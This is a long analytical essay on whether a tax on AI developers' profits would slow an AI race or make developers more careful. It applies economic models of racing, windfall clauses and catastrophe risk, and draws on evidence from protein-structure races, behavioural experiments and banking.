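The U.S. government could offset even a large tax on AI profits, because it writes the tax code, borrows cheaply, and buys computing for the world's best-funded military. It could do so quietly by leaving existing write-offs in place, since each dollar deducted would save developers more once the surtax raised their tax rate.

American states could not make up what the tax takes. Most have to balance their budgets, and they can waive only their own taxes, which most already do for data centers. A state could attract a project from its neighbor, but it couldn't return 30% of Amazon's AI profits.

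China has the money to support its AI developers, and its government can direct state banks, funds and provincial power prices toward AI. But an American tax wouldn't fall on most Chinese developers' profits, so Beijing would have little to refund unless it passed a tax of its own. Chinese developers are also short of advanced chips, which subsidies can't quickly buy. The most advanced American chip they can get a license for is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. He was defending American chip policy, though, and the Chinese commentators in Asia Times think more restrictions would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. While chips are the bottleneck, more subsidies will mostly raise the price of the chips China already has.

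A few rich governments could fund American developers directly. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI and xAI. A state investor that wants influence or access may accept a low return, so it could replace some of the investors a tax drives away. The US government would have to allow these investments, and might refuse if the ownership stakes grew large.

Most other governments couldn't make up much of what the tax takes. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than twice Britain's annual defense budget, and European Union rules limit the aid that member states can give to companies. If France taxed the profits of Mistral, its leading AI developer, it could easily afford to give the money back, but it couldn't afford to do the same for Amazon.

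## Does a tax narrow the gap between winning and losing?

Almost any profit tax narrows the monetary gap between winning and losing. But developers weigh that gap against what they have to give up to win, which a tax can also shrink. If the tax shrinks both by the same proportion, it leaves developers poorer but gives them no new reason to slow down.

To go faster, developers spend money on chips and staff and accept a higher chance of a disaster that would end their profits. Whether a tax changes either trade-off depends on what firms can deduct, who gets the revenue, where the tax starts, and whether the rate keeps rising as profits grow.

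### What firms can deduct

In the contest between three equal firms for a prize of 900, each firm spent 200 with no tax and 140 under a 30% tax with no deductions. Under a 30% cash-flow tax, firms deduct everything they spend, and the government covers 30% of the losers' costs. If each firm spends 200, the winner makes 700 before tax and keeps 490, while each loser is down 140 instead of 200. The tax narrows the gap between winning and losing from 900 to 630, but each firm still spends 200 because another unit of spending now costs it only 0.7.

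If the tax takes a share t of the prize, and each unit of spending saves a firm d in tax, the tax multiplies spending by (1 − t)/(1 − d). When t and d are equal, this factor is 1 and the tax does not slow the race. The figures below apply this formula to several tax rules and are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Tax | Each firm spends | All three spend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
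| 30%, everyone deducts costs | 200 | 600 |
| 30%, only the winner can deduct costs | 168 | 504 |
| 30%, no deductions | 140 | 420 |
| 21% tax and 30-point surtax, both with deductions spread over five years | 175 | 525 |
| 21% tax with deductions, 30-point surtax without | 124 | 372 |

The row in which only the winner can deduct applies to startups with no other income. The five-year row assumes 8% interest, as in the earlier example of a company buying servers. Making firms wait for their deductions lowers spending more under a surtax. With the 21% tax alone, each firm's spending would fall only to about 193.

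In the last row, the surtax has a larger effect than a 30% tax would have by itself. The ordinary tax already takes 21 of every 100, so the surtax takes 30 of the 79 the firm would otherwise keep, or 38%. The surtax also offsets none of the firm's costs.

Profit taxes, the kind people most often propose, are among the weakest at slowing a race because they usually let firms subtract their costs. If Senator Kelly's tax on "excess profits" lets firms subtract what they spend on chips, it will raise money from the winner without making the chips less worthwhile. Senator Wyden's proposed tax on data centers' gross receipts would slow a race more per dollar raised, because firms would pay it on what they take in before subtracting any costs. Such a tax also falls on firms that are losing money, which is one reason legislatures usually tax profits instead.

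The effect of Senator Sanders's bill on racing would depend on whose money a company spent. When a half-nationalized company spent its own cash, the government would bear half the cost and collect half the winnings, so the other shareholders would want as much racing as before. New investors would be worse off, because the government, which got its shares for free, would collect half of what their money earned. In the contest, a firm funded entirely by new investors would bear the full cost of competing for a prize of 450, and three such firms would spend 100 each.

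Deductions also affect who wins. Suppose one of the three firms resembles Alphabet and can deduct its costs from other profits even if it loses, while the other two are startups that can deduct only if they win. Under a 30% tax, the startups cut their spending to about 153 each. The large firm faces weaker competition and raises its spending to about 219. Total spending falls by an eighth, and the large firm's chance of winning rises from 33% to 42%.

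### Who gets the money

So far we have assumed that developers don't care how the government spends the revenue. In the windfall-clause model of Bova and colleagues, they do. There, τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives up, and w measures how little the firms value what that share pays for. It ranges from 0, where they value a dollar spent this way as much as a dollar of their own, to 1, where they don't value it at all. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the payment being voluntary, so it also applies to a tax.

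The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gets some satisfaction from the rest, for a total of 1 − τw. A loser gets the same satisfaction from the public spending, plus whatever it would have got from a rival's success, reduced by the tax. Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of (1 − τ)e, where e is the enmity before the tax. Enmity compares the gap with what the winner would lose in a disaster, so the new enmity is:

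e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose enmity starts at 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so that with no tax it chooses a safety level of 0.3. A 50% tax then has these effects:

| How firms value the revenue | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff | New enmity | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as their own money (w = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Half as much (w = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
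| Not at all (w = 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The tax halves the gap between winning and losing to 0.5 in every row, but safety doubles in the top row and doesn't change in the bottom one. A firm that places no value on the tax revenue has half as much to gain by winning, but also half as much to lose if its AI causes a disaster, so it takes the same risk as before.

At a more ordinary rate of 30%, the winner's safety would be 0.43 if firms valued the revenue fully, 0.36 if they valued it half as much, and 0.3 if they placed no value on it. To make the leader completely safe, the tax would have to take 70% of the prize in the first case and 82% in the second. In the third, no rate below 100% would be enough.

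Bova and colleagues find that the leader itself might want one of those rates, even though they sound impossible to pass over the industry's objections. With w at 0.5, the 82% payment cuts the value of winning to 0.59, but the leader is then certain to collect it. Without the payment, the leader has a 30% chance of collecting 1. When the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader does best with the smallest payment that removes all risk of disaster, as long as w is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without the payment. In this example the limit is 0.77.

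No one knows the value of w for an actual tax. Dario Amodei, who suggested taxing companies to fund a basic income, may value that use of the money quite highly, but a pension fund that owns shares in an AI company probably doesn't. Shareholders' w is probably close to 1 for most of the ways Congress would spend the money, and Congress has no particular reason to choose programs that please them.

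The money also has to be used the same way whoever wins. An American developer that loses to another American developer still lives in a country with the new basic income, but if it loses to a Chinese developer, there may be no American windfall to tax. Bova and colleagues don't settle how a clause would work across borders or among competitors that aren't firms.

### Paying the loser

A government could do more to narrow the gap by giving the tax revenue to the firms that lose. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players each deciding when to release AGI. Releasing it costs I, and it works as intended with probability π. If it works, the player who released it gets most of its value V, and the follower gets a share S. If it fails, both suffer the same disaster.

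Tan argues that fear of a disaster gives neither player a reason to let the other go first, because the disaster hurts the follower as much as the leader. Each player releases its AI as soon as leading is worth more than following, which happens when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). If the release costs 40 (I), the AI has an 80% chance of working (π) and the follower gets nothing (S = 0), V must reach 50.

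Tan doesn't consider an ordinary profit tax, but the formula is easy to adapt:

| What happens to 30% of the AI's value | V at which a player releases its AI |
|---|---|
| The player that released it keeps it | 50 |
| The government takes it, no deduction for the cost | 71 |
| The government takes it and covers 30% of the cost | 50 |
| The rival gets it, no deduction for the cost | 125 |

Paying the rival works better because each dollar paid makes winning worth a dollar less and losing worth a dollar more. If the players shared the value equally, the gap would vanish and neither would hurry to be first. The deduction rule still matters. If the rival received 30% of the leader's profit after costs, and bore 30% of any loss, leading would pay better once the AI was worth 50, the same threshold as with no tax.

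The three-firm contest gives a similar result. A 30% tax without deductions raises 270, and if the government splits that money between the two losers, the gap falls to 495 and each firm spends 110 instead of 140.

Tan presents this payment as a windfall clause, but the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues designed gives the money to humanity at large, so a losing developer would get only a small share. Few legislators would vote to tax Anthropic to pay OpenAI, and a payment for losing would attract firms with little chance of winning. Tan also means the two players to be the United States and China. No government can tax both, which is presumably why the paper calls the clause a treaty mechanism.

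### The chief executive's share

A badly designed payment could widen the gap between winning and losing for the person making the decisions. The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without a windfall clause, the executive gets 10% of the profits. If the company has promised to donate half its profits and the executive chooses the recipients, the executive keeps 5% and gives away another 50%.

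On profits of $100 billion, the executive would keep $5 billion and control $50 billion in donations, instead of keeping $10 billion. The executive gains if they value a dollar to donate at more than ten cents of their own money. If they value it at fifty cents, winning is worth three times as much to them with the clause as without it. The post compares control of the donations to "a massive slush fund for political pet projects", and points out that very rich people often care more about politics than about another yacht.

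A clause also makes losing worse. Rival executives usually own shares in many companies, directly or through funds, so a competitor's success makes them somewhat richer. The clause reduces that gain and lets the competitor spend the money on causes the executives may detest.

In the comments on the post, one reader objects that the original proposal would put the money in a trust outside the developer's control. The author replies that no firm seemed to have set up such a legally binding trust, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. Another reader asks whether board oversight would help. The author doubts it, since many technology founders have extra votes or boards full of friends.

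The author's own remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as the US federal government or everyone on Earth in equal shares. A tax does this automatically, because the winner has no more control over the money than any other large taxpayer. The problem could return if Congress let firms reduce an AI tax by giving to charities of their choice. According to the post, American law generally limits a company's deduction for donations to 10% of its income, so Congress would have to create this loophole deliberately.

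### Taxing only what the winner gains

Even if developers place no value on the tax revenue, a tax can reduce enmity by taking a larger share from the winner than from the losers. In the earlier example, enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.43 because the tax took 30 from the winner's 100 and nothing from the loser's 40. A 30% tax on both would have left them with 70 and 28, and enmity would still have been 0.6. The tax lowers enmity to 0.43 only if it has a threshold that the loser doesn't reach.

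In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives an idea of how much this could matter. The paper models three identical AI developers during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Each uses 5% of it for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models.

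More research gets a developer through the takeoff sooner, but leaves it less time to learn how to make AI safe. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If any of the three developers causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, each has a business worth B, and one also wins commercial leadership, worth 3B.

Arriving early improves a developer's odds of getting the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

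Each developer keeps slowing down until another month of delay would remove too little danger to be worth it. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, a running total in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With three developers, a month of delay has to lower the hazard by about 0.0075 + 0.15 × π to be worth it, where π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to have if they survive. The three businesses are worth 3B together and the prize is worth another 3B, so π is 0.5 and the required reduction is 0.083. Few months of delay lower the hazard that much, so the developers hurry.

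Gan doesn't model a profit tax, but a tax matters in this model only through π. Suppose each losing business earns 100 and the winner earns 400. A tax of two thirds, with different thresholds, would have these effects:

| Profit the tax applies to | Winner keeps | Each loser keeps | Prize's share of the total (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 400 | 100 | 0.50 |
| All profit | 133 | 33 | 0.50 |
| Profit above 50 | 167 | 67 | 0.33 |
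| Profit above 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Profit above 250 | 300 | 100 | 0.40 |

Taxing all profit raises the most money but does nothing to slow the race. The best threshold for the tax is the profit a developer would earn if it lost. A lower threshold also taxes profit the developer would earn even if it lost, and a higher one leaves part of the extra profit from winning untaxed.

In the paper's model, when π falls to 0.25, developers put 8% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%, and the takeoff lasts 29 months instead of 18. Lowering π that far would take a tax of two thirds, which is very high. Applying the paper's equations to a 30% tax on the prize alone gives a π of 0.41, with roughly a quarter of computing power going to research, a chance of catastrophe of about 66%, and a takeoff of about 22 months.

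These equations also help estimate how much later AI arrives when developers cut their effort, a question the contest left open. In Gan's model, cutting research's share of computing power by 30% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only about 20, because the supply of computing power keeps growing.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls the figures a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The 50% research share and the size of the prize are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a head start improves the odds of winning, so Gan picks the value that makes three competing developers choose the assumed 50%. The model therefore assumes, without testing, that the prize is what makes developers go so fast, and calculates how they would respond to a smaller one.

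Halving π lowers the chance of catastrophe by fewer percentage points when AI is less dangerous. Gan also fits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The paper doesn't halve π in this version, but its equations imply that doing so would lead developers to cut research from 50% to about 17% of their computing power, and that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 17%. That is a drop of 8 percentage points instead of 26, though the proportional drop is about a third in both cases.

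The prize also accounts for less of the danger in this version. Developers hurry partly because they want their money sooner and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. A tax on the prize changes neither reason. Removing competition for the prize entirely would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the 75% case, and 69% in the 25% case. If developers first had to count all the danger they create, removing the competition would close only another 39% and 20% of the gap, respectively.

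Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers would choose more than 50% research even with no prize. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk from AI, but these estimates aren't specifically for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at full speed below about 12% can't use this model to argue for taxing the prize.

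The tax has less effect when the prize is larger. Say the prize is worth 27 times a losing business instead of 3 times, so π starts at 0.9. A two-thirds tax on the prize lowers π only to 0.75. If the developers start from the same speed as before, research falls to about 27% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to about 67%. A developer that would have almost nothing if it lost has little to protect except its chance of winning. The tax makes that chance worth less, so the developer also has less reason to avoid a catastrophe. If losers get nothing, the tax takes the same share of everything, whatever its threshold.

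Real developers would also need different thresholds. If Alphabet came second in AI, it would still earn a great deal from advertising, while a startup that came second might earn nothing. A threshold low enough to tax all of the startup's profits from winning would also tax profits that Alphabet would earn even if it lost. Raising the threshold to exempt those profits might leave the startup untaxed even if it won. Congress could base each firm's threshold on its past profits, but a startup with no past profits would then pay the tax from its first dollar of profit, which could discourage investors.

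### Why the rate would have to keep rising

A threshold may not be enough if developers expect their profits to keep growing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while neither firm is ahead of safety knowledge, but once one is, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

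Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Racing at top speed instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − g of progress in each period. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress offsets part of the gain from its own. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth.

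Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below the lower number, the firms can't sustain a slower pace, because each would do better by racing. If it is above the higher number, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If it is between the two, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. They may both race or both keep pace with safety, and both would prefer the slower outcome.

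In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss taxes, but a flat tax would take the same share of profits at every moment, so it wouldn't change which strategies are best in their model. If a firm's profit doubles from 100 to 200, a 30% tax leaves it with 70 and then 140, which is still double. The tax changes neither α nor β, so the cutoffs stay at 0.5 and 1, and it doesn't change the hazard. Development costs nothing in this model, so there are no deductions to complicate the result.

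A graduated tax, which takes a larger share of larger profits, does change the comparison. One simple version lets a firm keep its profit raised to the power 0.8. A firm that makes 10 keeps 6.3, one that makes 100 keeps 40, and one that makes 1,000 keeps 251. After-tax profit grows 0.8 times as fast in percentage terms, so α falls to 1.6 and β to 0.8. The cutoffs become 0.4 and 0.8. The effective hazard falls to about 0.86 because it depends partly on how fast profits grow. That is just above the higher cutoff, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

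Firms could still end up racing under a milder tax. If they keep their profit raised to the power 0.9, a firm that makes 1,000 still pays half of it in tax, but the hazard is about 0.88, which is below the higher cutoff of 0.9.

The same authors had found a similar pattern two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a simpler model. In that model, firms that stop developing can't start again, and each sees immediately when the other stops. They go no further than the point where the danger of one more step equals the percentage it would add to profit. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize, and the size of the prize doesn't affect this limit. With one set of values from the paper, the limit is about 3.5 units of progress. A flat tax wouldn't change it, but the tax that lets firms keep their profit to the power 0.8 would lower it to about 2.9.

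Fudenberg and Koh find a case in which a larger market makes firms stop sooner. Firms in a large market already earn good margins, so further progress raises their profits by a smaller percentage.

In the three-firm contest, by contrast, doubling the prize doubled spending, because firms there buy speed with money, and a dollar is worth the same to them however large the prize is. In the other two models, firms gain speed by putting their future profits at risk, so a larger prize gives them more to lose as well as more to gain. Real developers both spend money and risk future profits, so a flat tax without deductions should make them spend somewhat less, even if it makes them no more afraid of a disaster.

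A windfall tax with one threshold falls between a flat tax and a graduated one, and it becomes more like a flat tax as profits grow. The table shows how much a firm's after-tax profit rises when its profit before tax rises by 10%:

| Profit before the rise | Flat 50% tax | 50% tax on profit above 100 | Firm keeps its profit to the power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 7.9% |
| 200 | 10% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
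| 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.9% | 7.9% |

The windfall tax halves the reward for further growth when a firm's profits are just above the threshold, but it is almost the same as a flat tax for a firm that makes a hundred times the threshold. This is a problem because people who worry about racing tend to expect enormous profits. A cap on profits would avoid this.

A graduated tax would also be easy to avoid unless the government treated related companies as one. Under the tax in the last column, a company that makes 1,000 keeps 251, but if it split into two companies that each made 500, they would keep 289 between them. The American corporate tax is a flat 21% of profit. The current proposal closest to this graduated tax is probably the Windfall Trust's progressive global corporate tax.

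## Does a smaller prize make developers more careful?

Even if a tax made developers spend less, they wouldn't necessarily take more care, because they might cut their safety work first. In Gan's model, a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the later danger, but only about 40% if developers spend no computing power on it and learn only what they pick up along the way.

Nobody seems to have measured how the size of the prize affects how much care AI developers take. The best evidence comes from biology, where the prize is credit for a discovery.

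### Important proteins, hurried work

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists design drugs. They post their results in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. The first team to work out a protein's shape gets the most credit, so each team has to decide whether to publish now or keep improving its work and risk coming second.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether scientists do worse work when more credit is at stake. They studied the first structure posted for each of 20,434 proteins. They estimated how much credit a protein offered by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured quality by combining three technical scores that the archive calculates or checks itself,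 so scientists can't inflate them. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and posting the structure.

University and company labs were over 60% more likely to be racing another team for a protein near the top of the range of importance (the 90th percentile) than for one near the bottom (the 10th). They finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the structures they produced were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. The same lead scientists did worse work on important proteins than on minor ones, so a tendency for careless scientists to choose important proteins doesn't explain the difference in quality.

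Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which is a good guide to difficulty. The effect on quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and care much less about being first. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs.

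| Important proteins compared with minor ones | University and company labs | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

Difficulty alone should have affected both groups' work on the important proteins about equally, so Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the groups to competition. They consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may also care a little about being first. They also ran a survey experiment that asked scientists in several fields to imagine a project and randomly varied how much competition it faced. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

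This is good evidence that a bigger prize can lead to worse work, but whether a tax would help depends on why. Suppose a team could publish now at 60% of the best possible quality, with a 70% chance of being first. In two more months it could reach 75%, but its chance of being first would fall to 50%. If the second team gets half the credit, publishing now is worth 0.6 × 0.85, or 51% of the project's full value, and waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, so the team waits. If the second team gets nothing, publishing now is worth 42% and waiting 38%, so the team publishes.

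In Hill and Stein's model, scientists do worse work on important proteins only because those proteins attract more teams, which makes waiting riskier. Doubling a protein's importance doubles the value of both publishing now and waiting, so it doesn't by itself change which one a team chooses. A smaller prize would therefore make scientists more careful by keeping some teams out. A tax could do the same in AI if it discouraged new developers, but it would have less effect on the handful that have already entered. A 30% tax would also probably reduce the prize by less than the difference in credit between an important protein and a minor one.

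Scientists hurry even though coming second still brings substantial rewards. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. AI developers might therefore still hurry if a tax narrowed the gap between winning and losing without closing it.

Rushing in structural biology is expensive but not disastrous. Other teams eventually redo most of the poor structures, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. An AI developer can often fix a flawed model after release too, but not after the kind of catastrophe that people who worry about racing have in mind.

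### Paying only for first place

Economists have also run many contests with volunteers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews this work and finds that people often take bigger risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, or when they have little chance of winning. The results vary with the contest's rules and who is playing. Tiokhin and Derex (2019) built a research game closer to Hill and Stein's subject, and found that competing players gathered less information before guessing and made more mistakes.

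A steep reward for winning encourages gambling. Suppose a player has 40 points, a rival has 50, and the player can take a gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 20 points and a 75% chance of losing 20. The gamble loses 10 points on average, so a player paid a dollar per point should refuse it. But a player paid only for winning should accept, because a 25% chance of winning is better than none.

Now suppose the player earns a dollar a point plus a $50 bonus for winning. The gamble costs $10 in points on average and adds $12.50 in expected bonus, so the player gambles. A 30% tax on everything cuts these to $7 and $8.75, and the player still gambles. A 30% tax on the bonus alone cuts the expected gain to $8.75 but leaves the cost at $10, so the player stops. The experiments on steep rewards therefore support a tax that makes the reward less steep, which an ordinary profit tax doesn't do.

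### Pairs of players in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han published the experiment closest to this subject in July 2026. They analyzed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half and paid more immediately. Games lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

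The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, and that people who generally disliked risk would play more safely. The results supported neither prediction, and people often played unsafely even when the maximum was 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, so it wasn't part of the original test.

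The rules of the game may explain part of this. The table shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds against a rival who always played safe:

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe move was enough to win by half a step, and it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. A player in the 90% group who made one such move therefore had a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of taking the whole prize instead of half.

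The prize was 100 units in every group, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller one would have made anyone more careful. Judging by the expected payoffs, it probably wouldn't have helped much in this game. With a prize of 50, a player who always played safe would have earned 34 units on average, and one who played unsafe once would have earned between 54 and 60.

When the researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just played safe and the two were level, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. After a safe move, players who had fallen behind also tended to play unsafe more often, but that evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. For players who had just played unsafe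 against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way.

The researchers found these patterns by searching the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Still, the patterns fit what AI companies say about one another. If developers mostly cut corners because a rival just did, a tax would make them more careful only by changing the behavior of whichever developer cuts corners first.

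### Having less to lose

In banking, smaller future profits seem to have led to more risk. A bank that fails loses its license and everything it would have earned later. Keeley studied American banks after deregulation exposed them to more competition, in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Banks that investors valued most highly relative to their assets held more capital against losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them safer. Keeley argued that competition had made bank licenses less valuable, so banks had less reason to protect them.

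*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) shows that a bank will gamble if the extra profit it can make now is more than its chance of failing multiplied by the future profits it would lose. The paper uses this rule to show that forcing banks to hold more capital can partly backfire, because it makes banks less profitable, so they have less to lose if they fail.

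An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it can either test a model fully or skip some tests and release the model early. Releasing early brings in an extra 15 this year, but there is a 20% chance of an accident at the end of the year that closes the company. If the company survives, its later profits are worth 100 today. Releasing early therefore costs it 20 on average in lost future profits, which is more than the 15 it gains, so it tests the model fully.

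| Tax | Gain from releasing early | Average loss of future profits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | Wait |
| 30% of all profit | 10.5 | 14 | Wait |
| 30% of future profit only | 15 | 14 | Release early |
| 30% of this year's extra profit only | 10.5 | 20 | Wait |

The tax on future profit makes the company less careful because it reduces what the company has to protect without reducing what it gains by hurrying. A real tax could easily work this way. Congress might delay the tax by two years, or tax only windfall profits above a threshold that a young company won't reach until later. Some of the gain from hurrying, such as admiration for releasing the best model, may never be taxable profit.

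In the last section's models, developers hurry to win very large profits, so a windfall tax on those profits could make them more careful. In this example, the large profits come later and are the company's reason not to hurry, so the same tax can make it more reckless.

Polborn (2025) models both effects together in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning, but also raise the chance of a catastrophe. Winning is worth V, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, and a catastrophe gives everyone −1.

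With two equal developers, each has 1 + V/2 to lose in a catastrophe, because it would also lose its half chance of winning. A bigger prize therefore gives a developer more reason to hurry and more reason to be careful. The developer keeps loosening its restrictions as long as making its technology 1% stronger reduces everyone's chance of survival by less than a certain percentage. If a developer's chance of winning is its share of the two technologies' combined strength, that percentage is V/(4 + 2V). A 50% tax on the prize changes it as follows:

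| Value of winning (V) | Largest drop in survival accepted, no tax | With a 50% tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 0.06% | −44% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.17% | −33% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.36% | −14% |
| 100 | 0.49% | 0.48% | −2% |

The tax helps most when the prize is small compared with everything else the developer would lose in a catastrophe. A founder who mainly fears dying in an AI disaster has a lot to lose besides the prize, so taxing the prize makes caution more attractive. For a developer that cares about almost nothing except winning, the tax reduces the gain from racing and the loss from a catastrophe by about the same proportion, so it has almost no effect.

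Polborn also finds that only the developer with the highest V matters. The most dangerous system determines everyone's risk, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match theirs. If a tax halved the prize for every developer except one with a V of 10, the whole industry would still be as reckless as that developer was willing to be. This makes an American tax less promising if any Chinese developer wants to win as badly as the American ones do.

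The size of the prize may also matter less than how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. If a slightly stronger system is almost certain to win, developers in this model drop nearly all their restrictions, even when they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

### More rivals, or weaker ones

A tax could also affect safety by changing the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms together put more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

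Polborn's earlier paper concludes nearly the opposite, that two rivals are the worst case and each additional one makes the race less reckless, but this holds only when the prize is small. In Polborn's formula, adding a third developer makes the race safer if the prize, V, is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. When V is 10, adding a third developer raises the largest drop in survival that developers accept from 0.42% to 0.51%. People who worry about an AI race usually think developers value winning very highly, and in that case both papers imply that a third developer adds to the danger.

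A tax that drove out a weak developer might therefore improve safety, even if it didn't slow the others. But some taxes would keep more developers in the race by discouraging mergers. Suppose the government takes half of each company's profit above 50. Two companies that earn 50 each owe nothing, but if they merge and earn 100, they owe 25.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. Above a certain number, firms race even though each expects AGI to hurt it more than help it, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. With only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, since the firms can afford to work on safety as well as speed.

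The clearest case in which a tax could slow AI down and still make it more dangerous is one where Congress takes money from three or four well-funded developers. AGI would arrive later, but they might also put less into making it safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is hard to reconcile with taxing them. Dziuda's result is about resources rather than the prize, though, and a profit tax would affect both. A startup that expects to pay the tax in ten years keeps the money it has today, unless its investors become less willing to fund it.

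A tax on AI profit alone could widen the gap between developers, and a wider gap has mixed effects on how careful they are. A leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions, as in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, but the firm behind it may take more risks to catch up. Even in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the trailing firm develops at top speed until it catches up, while the leader may wait for safety to improve.

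Whether that is dangerous depends on who can cause a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system creates risk, so the lagging firm does no harm until it catches up. In Polborn's, any developer can cause a catastrophe by being reckless enough. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for present-day accidents, since a system doesn't have to be the most advanced to break into someone's computers. But the leading developer is probably more likely to lose control of a far more capable AI.

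### Gains and losses at different firms

A tax on AI profits can reduce both what a developer could gain by hurrying and what it could lose in a disaster. It should make the developer more careful if it takes a larger share of the possible gain than of the possible loss, and less careful if the reverse is true. If the shares are equal, the tax shouldn't affect the developer's care much, unless it leaves too little money for precautions.

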